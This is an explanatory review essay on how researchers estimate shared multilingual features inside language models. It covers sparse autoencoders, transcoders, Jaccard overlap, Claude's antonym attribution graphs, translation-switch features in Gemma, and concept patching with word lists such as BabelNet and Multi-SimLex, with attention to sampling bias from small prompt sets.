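# How the choice of prompts and translated texts affects estimates of the features that languages share inside language models

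## What does it mean for languages to share features, and how is the share counted?

Large language models work in dozens of languages, and researchers want to know how much of a model's internal processing is common to all of them. A model might process each language separately, or it might have a common core that works on meanings, with other parts that convert French or Chinese text into those meanings and back again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said publicly that English, French and Chinese share features inside Claude, and takes this as a sign of "a degree of conceptual universality".

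To measure how many features two languages share, researchers give a model the same content in both languages, note which features activate for each version, and count the features that activate for both. The result depends on the model, the texts the researchers chose, and the total they divided the count by to get a share.

### Features, and the tools that find them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the token has a long list of numbers attached to it, which are the model's internal activity. A position in this list (a "neuron") usually doesn't stand for just one thing. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which one neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue,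 web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) also gives, is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list. A direction is a feature if, when the activity contains a lot of that pattern, the text tends to have a recognisable property, such as being about smallness or being in French.

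The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that researchers train on the activity of a finished model. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, write it in two lines:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here *x* is the activity at one token. The first line turns it into a much longer list, *f*, with one entry for every feature in the dictionary, and ReLU sets the negative entries to zero. The second line rebuilds the activity by adding up the feature directions, each scaled by its entry in *f*. Training pushes the rebuilt version towards the original while keeping most entries at zero. To keep entries at zero, some designs use a penalty, some keep only the largest few entries, and some remove entries below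 a threshold set for each feature. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes SAEs as typically having hundreds of active features out of tens of thousands or more, and never reconstructing the activity perfectly. Other SAEs have fewer active features. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used dictionaries of 16,384 features, of which about 22 were active at the last token of a sentence at one middle layer.

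Features depend on the dictionary as well as the model. A bigger dictionary divides the same activity into different features. The training text may matter too. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on mostly English text, though they checked that the SAEs also reconstructed activity from other languages reasonably well.

An SAE describes the activity at one point in the model, while a transcoder imitates a step of the computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as wider but mostly inactive stand-ins for the model's MLP layers, the blocks that process each token on its own. *CLT-Forge* (2026) explains that in a standard transcoder, features read at one layer rebuild the output of that same layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, they can also contribute to the output of later layers. This can change the count, because a concept that persists through ten layers can be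 one feature instead of ten. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and report on the order of a hundred active features per token.

The stand-in only approximates the original model. On a small 18-layer model, the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained picked the same next token as the original about half the time. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose true computation is known, that these transcoders can represent a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts. This problem matters more for claims about how features affect one another than for counts of which features respond, but it also affects counts of influential features.

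### Why the texts are translations of each other

If a model is given an English sentence about a flooded town and then a French sentence about a football match, different features activate, and we can't tell whether the language or the subject caused the difference. Parallel text, which is text in two or more languages that is meant to have the same meaning, controls for the subject. If the meaning is the same, any difference in active features should come from the language.

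Deng and colleagues state the assumption that, ideally, "the main difference between multilingual data is the language". They took ten languages from FLORES-200, a collection of English sentences with translations into about 200 languages, and searched for features that respond far more strongly in one language than in the others. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) uses 500 groups of parallel sentences from the same collection, but claims to control for meaning only "approximately".

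The same reasoning can also show what languages have in common. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Claude translate a set of paragraphs into French and Chinese. If the same features respond to a paragraph and its translation, but not to unrelated paragraphs, the model must be representing the content in a format that does not depend on the language.

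### Three fractions with one name

People who write about "the share" of common features may mean any of three things:

- the overlap between the features that respond to two particular texts;
- the fraction of a whole dictionary that responds in several languages;
- the fraction of features that have the same causal effect in several languages.

These have different denominators, and a model can score high on one and low on another.

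Overlap starts from the active feature set, the set of features that respond to a given text. Karne takes the features that respond at the last token. Lindsey and colleagues take every feature that responds anywhere in the paragraph. Both then compute the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, separately at each layer. For two texts with active feature sets *A* and *B*:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

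The overlap is the number of features active for both texts, divided by the number active for either. If each text has 15 active features and 8 of them are the same, the number active for either is 15 + 15 − 8 = 22, where subtracting 8 avoids counting the shared features twice. The overlap is then 8/22 = 0.36. But 8 of the 15 features in each text, or 53%, are also active for the other, so both "about a third" and "more than half" correctly describe how much the two texts share.

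The Jaccard index is the lower of these two numbers unless the sets are identical or have nothing in common. When both sets are the same size, a Jaccard index of 0.5 means that the texts share two thirds of their features. Unequal sizes also limit how high the index can go. If one text has 15 active features and the other has 30, the index cannot exceed 0.5, even if all 15 are among the 30.

The dictionary fraction is the share of all features in the dictionary that respond in more than one language, regardless of how many texts they respond to. If a dictionary has 10,000 features and only 100 respond in both languages, the dictionary fraction is 1%. Overlap can be much higher if those 100 respond very often. For example, if a text and its translation each have 20 active features, and 10 of the 100 are active in both, the overlap is 10/30, or one third. The two measures differ because features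 that respond often count more toward overlap, whereas the dictionary fraction counts a feature that responds once in a million tokens the same as one that responds in every sentence.

The share also depends on how responding is defined. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) considered only features that, in at least one of 15 languages, responded to more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the example texts. They then assigned each feature to every language where its response rate was at least half its highest rate. Of about two million features in a small Llama model, this method classified 540 as specific to a single language. The filter suits their purpose of finding features that track a language itself. But it would exclude a feature for bridges, whether that feature worked in one language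 or all fifteen, because most sentences are not about bridges. Features that fail the filter are therefore not evidence for or against a common core.

To measure the causal fraction, researchers switch a feature off or turn it up and check whether the model's behaviour changes in the same way in each language. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did this for features that respond when a model is about to begin a translation. It searched for them in four set-ups: English to Chinese with an English instruction, Chinese to English with a Chinese instruction, and Chinese to Japanese with an instruction in either Chinese or English. In Gemma 2, an open model from Google, 22 features appeared in all four, and coincidentally the number was the same in the newer Gemma 3. By the standard of activity, all of these features are shared.

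Then Nguyen and colleagues set each feature to zero or doubled it, and scored the resulting translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. One feature per model behaved as a common mechanism should. In Gemma 2, doubling it raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points across the four set-ups, and setting it to zero lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9. The other 21 features, more than 95% of the total, mostly had small effects or effects that changed sign from one set-up to the next.

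That 5% doesn't establish the true rate of sharing, because the test covered only one behaviour. A feature could do the same job in Chinese and Japanese without affecting translation quality. Nguyen and colleagues also intervened on features one at a time, and they acknowledge that the rest may matter in combination. For grammar, causal evidence suggests that shared features do matter. Brinkmann and colleagues trained classifiers to identify properties such as tense and number from a model's activity. When they removed the features shared by several languages, accuracy in a Llama model fell to 61% on average, which they describe as near chance.

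Some studies select features by influence before measuring their overlap. Brinkmann and colleagues picked the 32 features with the most influence on each classifier and then computed intersection over union, which reached 50% for some concepts. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the model's final output score. Overlap among influential features is worth measuring, but it isn't comparable with overlap among all the features that responded.

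### Is 0.36 a lot?

Some features respond to punctuation, news prose or the end of a sentence, so even unrelated texts have features in common. The overlap figure alone therefore can't show how much of the sharing comes from meaning. The unrelated-text baseline is the overlap between texts in the same two languages that do not share a meaning. Lindsey and colleagues measured it with unrelated paragraphs. Karne matched each sentence with an unrelated one of nearly the same length and found a baseline of 0.13, compared with 0.39 for English sentences and their Russian paraphrases.

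The upper end needs a reference as well. A text has an overlap of 1.0 with an exact copy of itself, but a translation is never an exact copy. Even within English, rewording a sentence changes some of its active features (Karne's average overlap was 0.63), so when a translation scores below 1.0, the change of language may not be the cause. A more realistic upper reference is the paraphrase ceiling, the overlap between two wordings of the same meaning in one language. Karne compares the paraphrase figure itself with 1.0, which is right for measuring how much wording matters but too strict for judging whether two languages share features.

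The meaning of the 0.36 overlap in the worked example depends on both the baseline and the ceiling. It is about halfway between a baseline of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.60, but only a tenth of the way from a baseline of 0.30 to a ceiling of 0.90.

The ceiling is approximate, though, because it depends on how freely the paraphrase rewords the sentence. Karne asked for different vocabulary and sentence structure wherever that sounded natural. A very literal translation into a closely related language might keep more of the original than such a paraphrase does. Both references also have to come from the same model, dictionary and counting rule as the figure they help to interpret. All the overlaps fell when Karne switched to a dictionary sixteen times larger, and they clustered near 1.0 when Karne summarised each sentence by its maximum values instead of its last token.

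### The assumption that no pair of texts meets

All of this assumes that the two texts differ only in language. Karne's Serbian material comes closest to meeting this condition, because Serbian uses both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet and software can convert one into the other without loss. But that material is one language in two scripts, and translations between two languages differ in other ways too, sometimes unavoidably. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that grammatical concepts do not map one-to-one across languages. Turkish has no grammatical gender, so a French version of a Turkish sentence has to add information that the original leaves out.

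Translators also make mistakes. Karne had Claude paraphrase 300 English sentences and translate the paraphrases into Serbian and Russian. Native speakers then compared these translations with professional translations of the original sentences. They corrected 88 of the Serbian texts, 74 of them for errors in meaning, and 28 of the Russian texts, all for unnatural phrasing. Most corrections changed only a few words, and the corrected sentences gave similar results to the others in Karne's analysis, so errors on this scale don't necessarily make an estimate unreliable.

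Still, departures from the ideal can push an estimate either way. A difference in meaning lowers the overlap and looks like a difference between languages. Leftovers of the original wording can raise it and look like common meaning. Four departures matter most:

- **Ambiguous words:** a word with several meanings rarely has a translation with the same several meanings, so two "equivalent" words may call up different concepts.
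- **Narrow prompt sets:** a handful of short prompts about everyday ideas can match closely across languages without being typical of what people write in them.
- **Translated style:** translated text differs systematically from text first written in the same language, and may carry over the structure of its source.
- **Cultural mismatch:** a faithful translation can still describe places, institutions and customs that are familiar to speakers of one language and foreign to speakers of the other.

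## What can a few hand-written prompts, such as antonym questions, show?

The narrowest test material is a single question. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The French prompt was *Le contraire de "petit" est "*. It ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next word has to be the model's answer. The model wrote "grand".

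With only a few prompts, researchers can trace a model's processing almost feature by feature and change parts of it to see how this affects the answer. But a result from one question may not hold for another.

### How the model gets from "small" to "large"

Lindsey and colleagues first made an attribution graph for each prompt. The graph maps the features that led to the answer and how strongly they influenced one another. They took the features from their cross-layer transcoder, removed those with little influence, and manually grouped the remaining ones that seemed to have the same role.

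The graphs for the English, French and Chinese prompts were very similar. Early features respond to small size at the word for "small", and features in the middle layers respond at the end of the prompt, when the model is about to give an opposite. Together they activate features for "large" that work in several languages. Other features track the language of the text, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French, and determine whether the answer is in English, French or Chinese.

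Lindsey and colleagues call the three parts the operand (small), the operation (antonym) and the language. The three prompts largely share the operand and operation features. The language features differ between prompts but serve the same function in each.

The three prompts did not share every feature, even in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual. Of the 27 features in those groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to stay in all three graphs. Neither fraction is a Jaccard index for the prompts, because the 27 exclude language-specific features.

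The features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their French or Chinese equivalents, which depended more on language-specific output features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the middle of the model is multilingual and that English is the default output language.

### Three swaps

An attribution graph describes the transcoder, which only approximates Claude, so it is a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing one part at a time in the original model.

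The researchers first changed the operation from antonym to synonym. They used an English prompt, *A synonym of "small" is "*, to find a group of synonym features at about the same depth as the antonym features. In each of the three languages, they then suppressed the antonym features and inserted the synonym ones, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. If French had its own separate machinery for opposites and synonyms, features from an English prompt should have had no effect or produced an English word.

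To change the operand, they took the heat features from an English prompt with "hot" in place of "small" and copied them onto the word "small", "petit" or "小". This is a form of concept patching, in which researchers copy the internal activity for one concept into a prompt about another to see whether the output changes to match. The model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.

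Finally, they replaced the early features that detect the language with ones that detect a different language. The answer changed language but was still the opposite of "small". *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports that intervening on a small set of language features in the final layers of other models similarly changed the output language.

The changed answers are better evidence than the changes in other features. Lindsey and colleagues' procedure holds activity at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees that some effects on features before that layer will match the graph. The procedure doesn't guarantee a match for the word the model writes, and they treat the effect on that word as the most important check.

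### What the swaps leave open

Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their activity in the synonym prompt, a strength that they call unnatural. The swap began to work at about four times that activity. At that level, a feature may affect the model in ways that it never does with ordinary text. So French and Chinese processing can use synonym features taken from English, but the experiment doesn't establish that it uses them in the same way at normal strength.

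On the other hand, the threshold was about the same in all three languages. In another experiment, on state capitals, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for other places. They found that the features for some places that aren't US states needed a stronger push, which they suggest is because those features fit the processing less well. If the English synonym features had fitted French or Chinese badly, they would probably have needed a stronger push in those languages too.

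The graphs also can't explain the middle step, which turns "small" into "large". Attention layers move information from one token to another, and the antonym features seem to work largely by changing which tokens the model attends to. But the transcoder replaces only the MLP layers, and the graphs take the attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues present this step as a kind of counterexample to their own method.

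Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) re-examined the French prompt in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, using a method that covers attention. They found that a limited set of attention heads, the separate units inside an attention layer, carries out the step from small to large. When they suppressed the "opposite" features that direct these heads, the model began to predict "petit" (small) or words such as "peu" (little) and "faible" (weak).

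This fills the gap for French. Kamath and colleagues' antonym example is only in French, so it doesn't show whether the same attention heads play the same role in English and Chinese.

### One question is one item

For this question, Claude's answers in three languages depend on shared features. This one example is enough to refute the claim that Claude processes each language entirely separately. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as "existence proofs", and the antonym study fits that description well.

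A few hand-written prompts do not show how often a model uses such shared routes. The nine combinations of three languages and three swaps all concern the word "small", so they are not nine independent pieces of evidence. Later work has often returned to the same prompt. Kamath and colleagues analysed it with a new method, and a 2025 review by researchers from several organisations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) includes a graph of it for Gemma 2. Repeating the prompt with a new method or model is useful, but it does not add evidence from other prompts.

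The review also points out that an attribution graph covers one prompt at a time. A graph can trace how a model adds 57 and 39 without revealing how it adds numbers in general. To find the general procedure, researchers usually have to compare many related prompts. Current tools make it easier to study prompts one at a time. The software described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) can build a graph from one prompt, whereas earlier methods required a dataset. Users of Neuronpedia, a public website for this kind of work, had made over 7,000 graphs by the time of the review.

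### Is "small" a typical word?

There are several reasons to doubt that "small" is typical of everything people write about, so one item may not be enough. Nobody has measured how these reasons affect the antonym result.

"Small" and "large" are common adjectives, and English, French and Chinese all have enormous amounts of text online, so a model has had many chances to learn that "petit" means "small". It may have learned such matches less well for rarer words, such as "frugal" and "lavish", or for languages with less text, such as Wolof. But a model with little Wolof text might instead rely more on features it learned from other languages. The antonym study can't show whether either happens, because it includes no rare words and no languages with little text.

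The form of the question matters too. "The opposite of X is" is an explicit request for an antonym, so all three prompts require the same operation. People rarely write like this. A model could use the same features for such questions in every language and still process a French novel rather differently from an English one.

A one-word answer can hide differences in meaning between languages. French "grand" can mean large, tall or great. "Un homme grand" is a tall man, while "un grand homme" is a great one. English divides this range among several words, and Chinese "大" has its own range, which includes being older. "Grand" is correct whether or not features for tallness and greatness are also active, and if those features have little influence on the answer, pruning removes them from the graph. A count of every active feature would include them, which would lower the overlap.

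So the prompt has some properties that probably favour sharing and one that could conceal a lack of it.

### How much three successes can prove

Lindsey and colleagues looked at more examples than "small". They report that language-independent features consistently performed the central part of the computation in the examples they examined. They give three simple prompts in which the key step uses the same important features in every language, even though the versions share no tokens.

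Suppose that these three prompts were random draws from all the simple questions one could ask, and that a fraction *p* of such questions have a common route. The probability that all three draws succeed is *p*³. To find the lowest value of *p* that is reasonably compatible with three successes, set this probability to 5%:

$$p^3 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.37$$

If a result holds for three questions out of three, the true share of questions for which it holds could still be as low as 37%, the one-sided 95% lower bound. With a single successful question the bound is 5%, however many languages the researchers try it in. Ten successes out of ten would raise it to 74%, and reaching 95% takes 59 out of 59.

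That calculation is generous, because nobody drew the prompts at random. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample". When researchers choose examples because they worked, readers will see three out of three whether the true share is 30% or 90%.

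The prompts without readable graphs may still have common features. A graph can fail because the transcoder reconstructs the activity badly, or because most of the computation happens in attention. Suppose, for example, that a quarter of multilingual prompts give readable graphs and all of those have a common route. If nothing is known about the rest, the share of all prompts with such a route could be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

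### An old mistake in the study of language

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark called this problem the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies the idea to claims about GPT-4 and retells a thought experiment that Clark took from earlier work by Coleman. One experimenter tests people on some nouns and verbs and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another experimenter picks different nouns and verbs and finds that people do significantly better on the verbs.

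Both can be right about the words they used, but they are wrong to draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general as if their choice of words made no difference. In statistical terms, they treat the words as a fixed effect when they should treat them as a random effect, one that would vary if they chose again.

A simplified formula shows why more data of the wrong kind doesn't help. If *W* words and *P* people contribute to an average, its variance is roughly

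$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{words}}}{W} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{P}$$

where each σ² measures how much results differ from one word, or one person, to the next. Testing a thousand more people shrinks the second term and leaves the first as it was. The same is true of extra features, layers or repeated runs in a study of a language model. The 27 features in the antonym graphs are 27 measurements of one item, and they can't reveal how much the result would change with another word.

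In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations and found that tests which ignore one source of variation can, in extreme cases, give false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. If the intended rate is one in twenty, such a test would give a false positive at least half the time when there is no real effect.

The usual remedy is a statistical model that estimates the variation between items separately from other sources of variation. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) does this for the text that language models produce, separating the effects of the prompt, the choice of model and the randomness of each answer. This approach would also suit measurements of internal features, but it needs more than a handful of prompts.

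Translated prompts avoid part of the problem. Coleman's experimenters compared different words, whereas the antonym study uses the same question in each language, so an unusually easy question will tend to be easy in all three. This makes comparisons between languages fairer, but it provides no information about questions outside the study.

Clark's objection also does not apply to claims about the tested items alone. Most of what Lindsey and colleagues say about the antonym route is limited in this way, and they used translated paragraphs to estimate how general the pattern is. Someone commits the fallacy when they cite the antonym question as evidence that Claude represents concepts in general independently of language.

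### More sentences, and a stricter test

Two studies of translation show what can go wrong when researchers simply use more text and look for features that keep appearing.

In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for features in Gemma 2 that make the model start translating. They used English-to-Chinese sentences to find candidate features, then doubled the activity of two of them. Translations from English into Chinese improved, as did those into Japanese, Russian and Arabic. They concluded that the features were language-agnostic. But every source sentence and every instruction was in English, so English was a fixed part of the experiment in Clark's sense.

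Nguyen and colleagues reproduced this method with different combinations of languages. They found 22 recurring features in each of two Gemma models, but only one per model had a consistent effect. Two of their four set-ups had no English source or target, and one of those had no English at all. They searched for features with 98 examples in each set-up. A feature had to be active in more than 60% of cases and strongly active on average, and removing it had to shift the model's activity in nearly the same direction each time. In Gemma 2, between 42 and 83 features passed in each set-up, and 22 passed in all four. They then tested the recurring features on 862 other examples.

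They also tested each model's one successful feature in 23 combinations of source, target and instruction language, drawn from six languages. In Gemma 2, doubling the feature raised the translation score by 1.0 to 7.5 points in all 23. In Gemma 3, the gains were smaller and were statistically significant in 19 combinations. Arabic to English with an Arabic instruction was the only combination where neither doubling nor removing the feature had a significant effect.

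The feature seems to affect whether the model translates at all. With the feature unchanged, Gemma 2 failed to produce a translation for 36% of the English-to-Chinese examples. Doubling the feature cut this to 22%, and removing the feature raised it to 53%. The same change made little difference to summaries or to finding names in a text, so it wasn't simply making the model better at other languages.

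The figure of one in 22 depends on what counts as success. In Gemma 3, six other features also raised the score when doubled and lowered it when removed in all four set-ups, though by less. Removing another feature lowered the score by 10 to 20 points in every set-up. Doubling that feature was harmful too, so it doesn't work as a translation switch, but it evidently does something important in all four.

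Even so, Nguyen and colleagues give good reason not to infer shared influence from shared activity. The antonym study has a milder gap between the two, with 20 features active for all three prompts but only 10 influential in all three. Its swaps are stronger evidence than features recurring across prompts, because the swaps changed the answers. The two studies are hard to compare directly, though, because Nguyen and colleagues changed one feature at a time, usually only doubling it, while Lindsey and colleagues changed whole groups of features at up to six times normal strength.

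Using more sentences solved only part of the sampling problem. With 862 examples and 23 combinations of languages, Nguyen and colleagues can generalise across sentences and, to some extent, across languages, but not across tasks, because they tested only one.

### Why researchers use small prompt sets anyway

Small prompt sets are useful because they allow causal tests that are very hard to do on ordinary text. To replace "small" with "hot", researchers need to know which token carries the concept, and they need a second prompt that differs only in that respect and an answer short enough to check. A newspaper paragraph meets none of these requirements, because it mentions dozens of things and many different words could come next. Researchers can run thousands of paragraphs through a model and count the features that respond in two languages, but they can't learn from the count which features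 the model needed.

Sorting the features by hand also takes time, so it is reasonable to do it carefully for one prompt before trying it on a hundred. Without the antonym study, researchers would have had a much vaguer idea of what to look for in a larger study.

Lindsey and colleagues took a middle way in another part of the same work, where they found that Claude often chooses a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends with it. After studying one couplet in detail, they took a random sample of 25 poems and inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the point where the model plans the next line. The line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. If each poem counts as one draw, the true rate for poems of that kind is probably between 50% and 85%. That range is wide, but the antonym study can't provide even a rough estimate of how often its findings hold.

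A study of antonym questions could draw adjectives at random from a frequency list, including some rare ones, and have speakers of each language check the translations. It would then run the operand swap at one fixed strength and report failures as well as successes. Sixty words would be enough for a useful bound, but the bound would apply only to adjectives and their opposites. Other kinds of question would need their own samples.

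## What happens when a test word has several meanings or several translations?

To test more words than "small", researchers ask a model to translate dozens or hundreds of single words, in prompts that are otherwise alike, and look at what happens inside the model each time. They must first decide which words in different languages count as equivalent. French "avocat" means both lawyer and avocado, and English "shop" can be "magasin", "boutique" or "commerce" in French. If researchers ignore this when they compile the list, they will mark some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct.

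### How the lists changed

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2, a Meta model whose training text was about 90% English, uses English as an intermediate step when it works in other languages. They used the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activity as if it came from the final layer and converts it into next-token probabilities. When Llama 2 translated French "fleur" into Chinese, English "flower" was more probable than "花" in the middle layers, and "花" became more probable only in the last layers.

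To make these probabilities easy to read off, the researchers searched Llama 2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with a single-token English translation. They found 139, mostly nouns. They then translated the words into German, French and Russian with DeepL, a machine translation service, and gave it an example sentence for each word so that it would pick the intended meaning. After filtering, 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words remained. The filter removed translations that began with the same token as the English word, because the first token would then not show which language the model was using. It also removed words that DeepL translated differently on their own and in the sentence.

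These rules affect which words get tested. Short, common words tend to have more meanings than long, rare ones, so selecting single-token words may favour ambiguous ones. One example prompt pairs French "siège", which can mean a seat, a headquarters or a military siege, with the Chinese word for "seat". The filter on shared beginnings has a more helpful side effect, since it removes many words that look alike in both languages.

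The single-token rule also held for every word only in Chinese and English. In French, 55% of the words were one token long, compared with 43% in German and 13% in Russian. When Llama 2 only had to repeat a word, the probability of the English word rose first in the middle layers for every main language except Chinese, where the English and Chinese probabilities rose together. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization may explain this difference. If so, part of the apparent detour through English comes from how the tokenizer divides the words.

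The earlier study accepted only one translation for each word, whereas Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, accepted several. They took 200 words for things one can picture, such as "ant", from a Basic English word list and looked them up in BabelNet, a database that groups words from many languages by concept. They counted any word BabelNet lists for a concept as correct, so "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" were all accepted for "shop". They present this as an improvement on translations by GPT-4, but according to the earlier study's appendix, DeepL produced the translations and GPT-4 wrote only the English example sentences.

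Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, also tried BabelNet but rejected it because its word lists were too broad, even after filtering. The list for "acid", for example, included many street names for LSD. The experiment also required pairs of concepts with no word in common in any of the study's 11 languages, and the long lists made such pairs hard to find.

Körner and colleagues instead used Multi-SimLex, a collection of 1,888 word pairs that people rated for similarity of meaning, with human translations in 13 languages. They ignored the ratings and pairings, extracted 2,147 concepts, and used 398 of them, all nouns. Human translators are less likely than machines to make errors with rare words or smaller languages. But each word again had only one accepted translation, so if the list has "wife" for French "femme", the automatic score counts "woman" as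 an error.

Researchers often reuse these lists. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) adapted the first two for languages such as Hindi, Tamil and Georgian, using machine translations that they checked by hand. Adapting the lists extends the results to more languages but, as with the repeated antonym prompt, adds little evidence about other concepts.

### Concept patching, step by step

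In the antonym study, Lindsey and colleagues manually patched one concept into a prompt about another. Dumas and colleagues turned this into a procedure that works for a whole list of concepts. Each of their prompts gives five example translations, then a word to translate.

Suppose one prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German "Buch" (book), and another asks for the Chinese translation of the French "citron" (lemon). The researchers run the first prompt and record the model's activity at the last token of "Buch". Then they run the second prompt, but replace the activity at the last token of "citron" with the recorded activity, from a chosen layer through the final one. If they start at an early or middle layer, the model outputs the Chinese word for "book", which combines the concept from the first prompt with the output language of the second.

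Dumas and colleagues point out that two hypotheses can explain this:

- **H1:** the model represents the concept and the language independently. It needs only one way of expressing concepts for each output language.
- **H2:** the concept is always tied to its language. The model has a representation of "book in German" and a separate route for turning it into Chinese, and needs such a route for every pair of languages.

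To tell them apart, they made several prompts about the same concept in different languages and averaged the activity:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(S_i)$$

Here *h*(*S*ᵢ) is the activity at the last token of the word for "book" in prompt *S*ᵢ. They used five prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as the output languages. If H1 is correct, the activity for each word is a concept part, *z*_C, plus a language part, *z*_ℓ, and averaging leaves the concept part as it was:

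$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If H2 is correct, there is no common *z*_C. The average is a mixture of five different things, and the model should translate it badly.

Averaging the activity across several languages made the Chinese word for the patched concept more probable than using activity from a single German-to-Italian prompt did, and the same happened in five other models. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words didn't help, so the improvement came from using several languages rather than several prompts. The models could also write a definition of a concept from its averaged activity, and these definitions matched BabelNet's about as closely as the ones they wrote when asked in the usual way, or slightly better.

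Dumas and colleagues used 200 pairs of prompts in their experiments, but in the first experiment those pairs came from only 41 concepts to copy from and 38 to overwrite. They calculated their confidence intervals over the pairs, so Clark's objection applies to any conclusion about concepts in general.

### Why does averaging help?

Dumas and colleagues compare averaging to a majority vote, in which several languages together give a clearer signal of the concept than one does. Körner and colleagues explain some of the gain less favorably. They applied concept patching to 26 saved training stages of EuroLLM, a small model that covers mainly European languages. They then read the patched answers, which for most language pairs were at least as accurate as the model's ordinary translations of the same concepts.

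Many of the errors in the ordinary French-to-English translations came from the word list or from copying. The model translated "femme" as "woman" where the list had "wife". In a slightly different case, it translated "pécheur" (sinner) as "fisherman", which is "pêcheur" in French. It also copied cross-language homographs, giving "coin" where the list had "corner" and "course" where it had "racing". Leaving "balustrade" unchanged was marked wrong because the list had "rail", although "balustrade" is also an English word.

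Patching changed several answers of this kind. The model's translation of "avocat" changed from "avocado" to "attorney", and its translation of Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". For French "tour", the model copied the word before patching and answered "tower" after it. Körner and colleagues conclude that some apparent gains come from the model choosing a different meaning or no longer copying the word, not from better translation.

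The design of the experiment supports them. In the ordinary French-to-English run, the prompt contains "avocat". In the patched run it doesn't, because the French prompt is about another concept and the patch comes from prompts that involve neither French nor English. Spanish, Polish and Chinese have different words for lawyers and avocados, and the human translators had already chosen the words for lawyers, so the patch carries the meaning intended in the list. The model also can't copy "tour" in the patched run, because the prompt doesn't contain it.

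The examples in the prompts may have encouraged copying. In one French-to-English prompt in the study's appendix, three of the five examples ("animal", "base" and "cage") are spelled the same in both languages. A model that then copies "tour" is following a pattern that worked for most of the examples.

We don't know how much of the gain comes from this, because Körner and colleagues give examples but no count. Native speakers sorted the patched answers into categories such as synonyms, broader terms and untranslated words, but they had no category for the wrong sense of an ambiguous word. The gain also doesn't extend to every concept, since patching made translations of the rarest ones from French and Spanish into English worse.

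The control experiments don't establish why averaging helps. When Körner and colleagues took the patch from the same language pair as the prompt they were changing, accuracy stayed the same or fell. This fits their explanation, because a patch from "avocat" is as ambiguous as "avocat" itself. It also fits the majority-vote explanation, because only one language pair contributes to the patch. A better test would use only concepts whose words have a single meaning and a different spelling in every language. If averaging still helped, the reason could not be a change of meaning or an end to copying. Neither study reports this comparison.

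### Choosing a meaning requires a shared meaning

Even if Körner and colleagues' explanation accounts for the entire gain, the results would still count against H2. An average over Spanish, Polish and Chinese can favour lawyers over avocados only if the activity for "lawyer" adds up across those languages, which requires the model to represent lawyers in a similar way in each. If every language had its own unrelated direction for "lawyer", the average would contain several weak signals, and we would not expect the model to turn them into "attorney". Similarly, removing "tour" from the prompt prevents copying, but it doesn't explain how activity from Finnish and Polish leads the model to write "tower".

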